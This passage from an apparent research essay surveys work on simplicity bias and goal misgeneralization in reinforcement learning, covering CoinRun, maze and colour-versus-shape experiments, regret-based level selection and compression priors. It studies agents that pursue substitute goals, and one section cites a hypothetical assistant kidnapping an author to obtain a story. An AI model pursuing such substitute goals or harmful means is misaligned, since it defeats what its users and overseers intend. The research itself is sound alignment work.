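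In the original CoinRun training, both policies have zero regret. The formula of Elliott and colleagues, F = nG + λ log n, therefore favors the policy with the lower λ however long training lasts. If the coin is sometimes elsewhere during training, "go right" has positive regret, and the formula eventually favors the coin-seeking policy.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make a similar prediction for supervised learning. They treat a learner as a compressor that has to describe both its rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. The learner switches from a simple shortcut to a more complex rule when this shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. If the coin is always on the right, a coin detector doesn't shorten the description of the data at all. If the coin is elsewhere in 2% of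 levels, the detector shortens it further with every such level, but has to be described only once.

We can test for simplicity bias more directly by changing its strength. Teney, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by learning new activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network, for particular tasks. On tasks where networks tend to learn shortcuts, they performed better with functions that favored more complex solutions. This is evidence that simplicity bias contributes to shortcuts in supervised learning. We would learn more from running the same experiment on CoinRun than from arguing further about which goal is simpler.

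Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, approximate a network's outputs along paths between data points with polynomials, and measure its complexity by the polynomials' effective degree. An experimenter could also use this measure to directly compare the policies of two agents, one trained with fixed coins and the other with random ones.

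### How rare can the telling levels be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how often training has to distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. Suppose returns are scaled from 0 to 1, and we accept any policy whose average return is within a fixed amount of the best possible. The paper proves that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than that amount, some acceptable policy pursues the substitute in every level. For example, an agent that ignores the cheese in 1% of levels loses at most 0.01 on average.

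The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they don't model the biases that determine whether it happens, so they also trained agents on three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first kind and on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent needed keys to open chests, and training levels usually had few keys and many chests. With standard training, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish mazes, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

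A simplicity bias might explain this difference. The corner is always in the same place, so the agent needs no detector to seek it, but it has to find a dish, just as it has to find the cheese. The corner should then have a larger advantage over the cheese than the dish does. But we arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results, and it doesn't explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun, where "go right" requires no detector either.

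Their remedy was to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. An adversary looks for levels where this gap is largest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese then encounters more and more levels with the cheese away from the corner. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods they tested learned the right goal when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals. The method that combined the most flexible adversary with the exact best return succeeded in all three environments at every positive percentage they tried, down to 0.001%. When it used estimated returns, however, the same method did worse than standard training in the key mazes.

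All these comparisons used the same network architecture and parameter-function map. The bias toward simple policies may also have been the same, but the choice of levels changed which simple policies could survive training.

### Shape, color and training history

Mazes with colored objects allow a more detailed test, because researchers can vary one feature at a time. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This seems to fit a simplicity bias, since an agent can read color from a single pixel but has to compare several pixels to recognize a shape.

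Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a different explanation after training more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. When they replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents chose the line instead of the yellow gem. The network receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent could find the yellow line with either. Agents that used mainly the green grid seemed to prefer the green line, while those that used mainly the red grid seemed to prefer the yellow gem.

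"Look for red" and "look for green" are equally simple, so simplicity can't predict which one an agent learns. Changing only the random seed changed the agent's preference. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Even if a bias toward simple policies describes most agents, it may not describe the one somebody deploys.

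Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally influenced agents' choices more than color did, the opposite of the preference Langosco and colleagues found. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular shapes and colors, training some agents in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional network they used, which processes images in small patches.

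Brown and Young's agents had surprisingly consistent preferences, given that training never required them to choose between two rewarding objects. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

The first-stage goal continued to matter after the second stage. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed target and divides the increase among its features according to how salient they are to the network.

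As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose "cross" gets four times as large a share of each update as any color, and the target value is 100. Training on a red cross gives 80 to "cross" and 20 to "red". If the second goal is a black cross, it already has a value of 80, so training adds only 20 more, with 16 going to "cross" and 4 to "black". Given a later choice between a red ring and a black ring, the agent prefers the red one, even though it was trained on black more recently.

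The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared across 298 agents (the original 108 and others that trained with distracting objects). Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse. A version that used both stages but left out their order did nearly as well as the full model, so the order had a fairly small effect. The study used one architecture and one random seed per agent, so the results may not hold for other networks.

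These results limit what a bias measured on random networks can predict. An agent entering its second stage of training doesn't start from random parameters. Even if a learner always found the simplest change to its current policy, the result would still depend on that policy. Large language models go through many stages of training, so their history may matter at least as much.

The form of the input also affects which policies are simple. Simplifying the environment doesn't help an agent whose policy relies on details of the old one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested trained game-playing agents on simplified versions of their games that people find at least as easy as the originals. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels coped well with changes of color, but they still failed on most changes to gameplay.

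### Deliberate uses of simplicity

Some researchers have used simplicity to make agents learn better. The architecture in *SimBa*, for example, rescales each observation, gives information a direct path from input to output, and normalizes the signals inside the network. The complexity score mentioned earlier comes from evaluating each untrained network at 90,000 points on a two-dimensional grid. The network returns one number for each point, and the score is the average frequency in the resulting pattern, so a network whose output varies slowly gets a low score.

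On difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, adding the direct path to a standard network raised the average return by 50 points. Adding normalization raised it by 150, and using all the components raised it by 550. Designs with lower complexity at random initialization generally had higher returns. Standard networks performed worse as they grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters, while SimBa networks improved.

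This doesn't show that the agents learned simpler policies. The score describes untrained networks with two inputs, while the agents' networks had many more inputs. Normalization also makes training more stable, which could explain part of the gain. The improvement with size came from enlarging the critic, whereas enlarging the policy network tended to reduce performance. No task had two goals that coincided in training and diverged later, so the experiments provide no evidence about which goal an agent would choose.

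*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* instead builds simplicity into the training objective. One version compresses the agent's actions with LZ4, an ordinary compression program. At each step, it lowers the reward by an amount proportional to the number of extra bits LZ4 needs to store the latest action after the previous ones. A second version trains a transformer to predict the agent's next action and penalizes actions to which the transformer assigns low probability.

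The LZ4 version matched or beat a standard method on most of eight simulated movement tasks. Rounding actions to two decimal places worked best. With no decimals, the compressor couldn't distinguish simple sequences from complex ones, and with too many, every sequence looked random. The transformer version learned to walk while holding one joint still. It earned the most reward per bit of information in five of the eight tasks, although on several of the walking and running tasks its return was only about three quarters of the LZ4 version's. Walking and running are repetitive, so these tasks favor methods that prefer repetition.

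Both versions penalize complex action sequences rather than complex policies. The agent that copies a patternless stream of observations has a simple policy, but it would receive the full penalty. The penalty can also change what the agent seeks, because the agent can reduce it by going to states where its actions will be predictable. In CoinRun, a long run to the right is probably more compressible than a detour to a coin on a high ledge. Rewarding compressible actions might therefore strengthen the wrong goal, but nobody appears to have tried it.

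### Does Occam's razor apply to policies?

The experiments do not settle whether there is any general reason to expect or prefer simple policies. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, has a well-known justification for predictions, and contributors to AI alignment forums have debated whether it extends to policies.

*Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* illustrates what people hope to gain from a bias toward simple policies. In its example, a user asks a very capable future assistant for a story. The assistant could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post predicts that a neural network would copy the story, because the instructions for copying are much shorter. A commenter objected that building a new agent to do the task can be simple even when that agent's actions would be complicated to explain.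 The author replied that a short description of such an agent is itself a short program for the task. This is correct, but it weakens the prediction, because "build something that gets me a story" may be a short policy even if the resulting trajectory includes a kidnapping.

The best argument against a razor for policies is that the razor works for predictions because probabilities have to add up to one, and expected reward has no such limit. A forecaster who considers one hypothesis more likely has to consider others less likely, so only a few hypotheses can have high probabilities, just as only a few messages can have short codewords. But discovering that one policy is better than we thought doesn't make any other policy worse. If two policies earn the same reward, it doesn't matter whether one is a simple rule and the other an enormous table.

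The best argument in favor is that nobody knows a policy's expected reward exactly. Training estimates it from a limited number of episodes, and a search through enough policies will find some that were merely lucky. A standard argument from learning theory, which we apply here to policies, shows how short descriptions protect against this. Give each deterministic policy a codeword of ℓ bits in a code where no codeword begins another, and score policies from 0 to 1 on the same n independently drawn levels. With probability at least 1 − p, no policy's average score exceeds its true expected score by more than

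√((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / (2n)).

With 10,000 levels and p = 1%, this margin is about 0.06 for a 100-bit policy and 0.59 for a 10,000-bit policy. A high score is therefore much better evidence for the short policy than for the long one. The reason is again that there are few short codewords, so this part of the justification for predictions does extend to policies.

However, the guarantee covers only new levels drawn in the same way as the training levels. In CoinRun, it supports the claim that "go right" will keep earning reward while the coin stays at the right-hand end, but it implies nothing about levels where the coin has moved. The argument also favors policies with short codewords, and the designer can choose any code in advance. The guarantee would be equally valid if the designer gave the shortest codewords to policies that seek coins. Predictions also depend on the choice of code.

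Another defense treats choosing a policy as a prediction problem, in which the agent takes its own actions as unknown and infers which policy is most likely, given that things turn out well. Elliott and colleagues do something similar when they make a policy's probability fall exponentially with its regret. But this requires a conversion rate between reward and probability. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the best policy stays the same, but regret becomes ten times as large and outweighs complexity after fewer trajectories. Ordinary prediction has a natural conversion rate, because description length and prediction error can both be measured in bits.

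None of this determines what gradient descent does. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues that training favors simple goals because a simple goal fixes fewer parameters. In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, and a search is more likely to reach the surface. The post concedes in a footnote that parameters encode policies rather than goals, and it assumes that simple goals allow simple policies. The safe with the 100-digit code is a counterexample, because opening it is a simple goal that requires a long policy.

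A reader of the post replied that the order in which a network learns solutions may matter more than how much parameter space each one occupies. One of the post's examples fits both views. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. Across 256 runs, agents first learned to chop every tree they could and only later learned to stop when about six remained. The simpler policy probably occupies more of parameter space, but an agent is also likely to discover it first. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could teach agents to conserve trees from the start, then train them where both policies earn the same reward and see whether they drift toward the simpler one.
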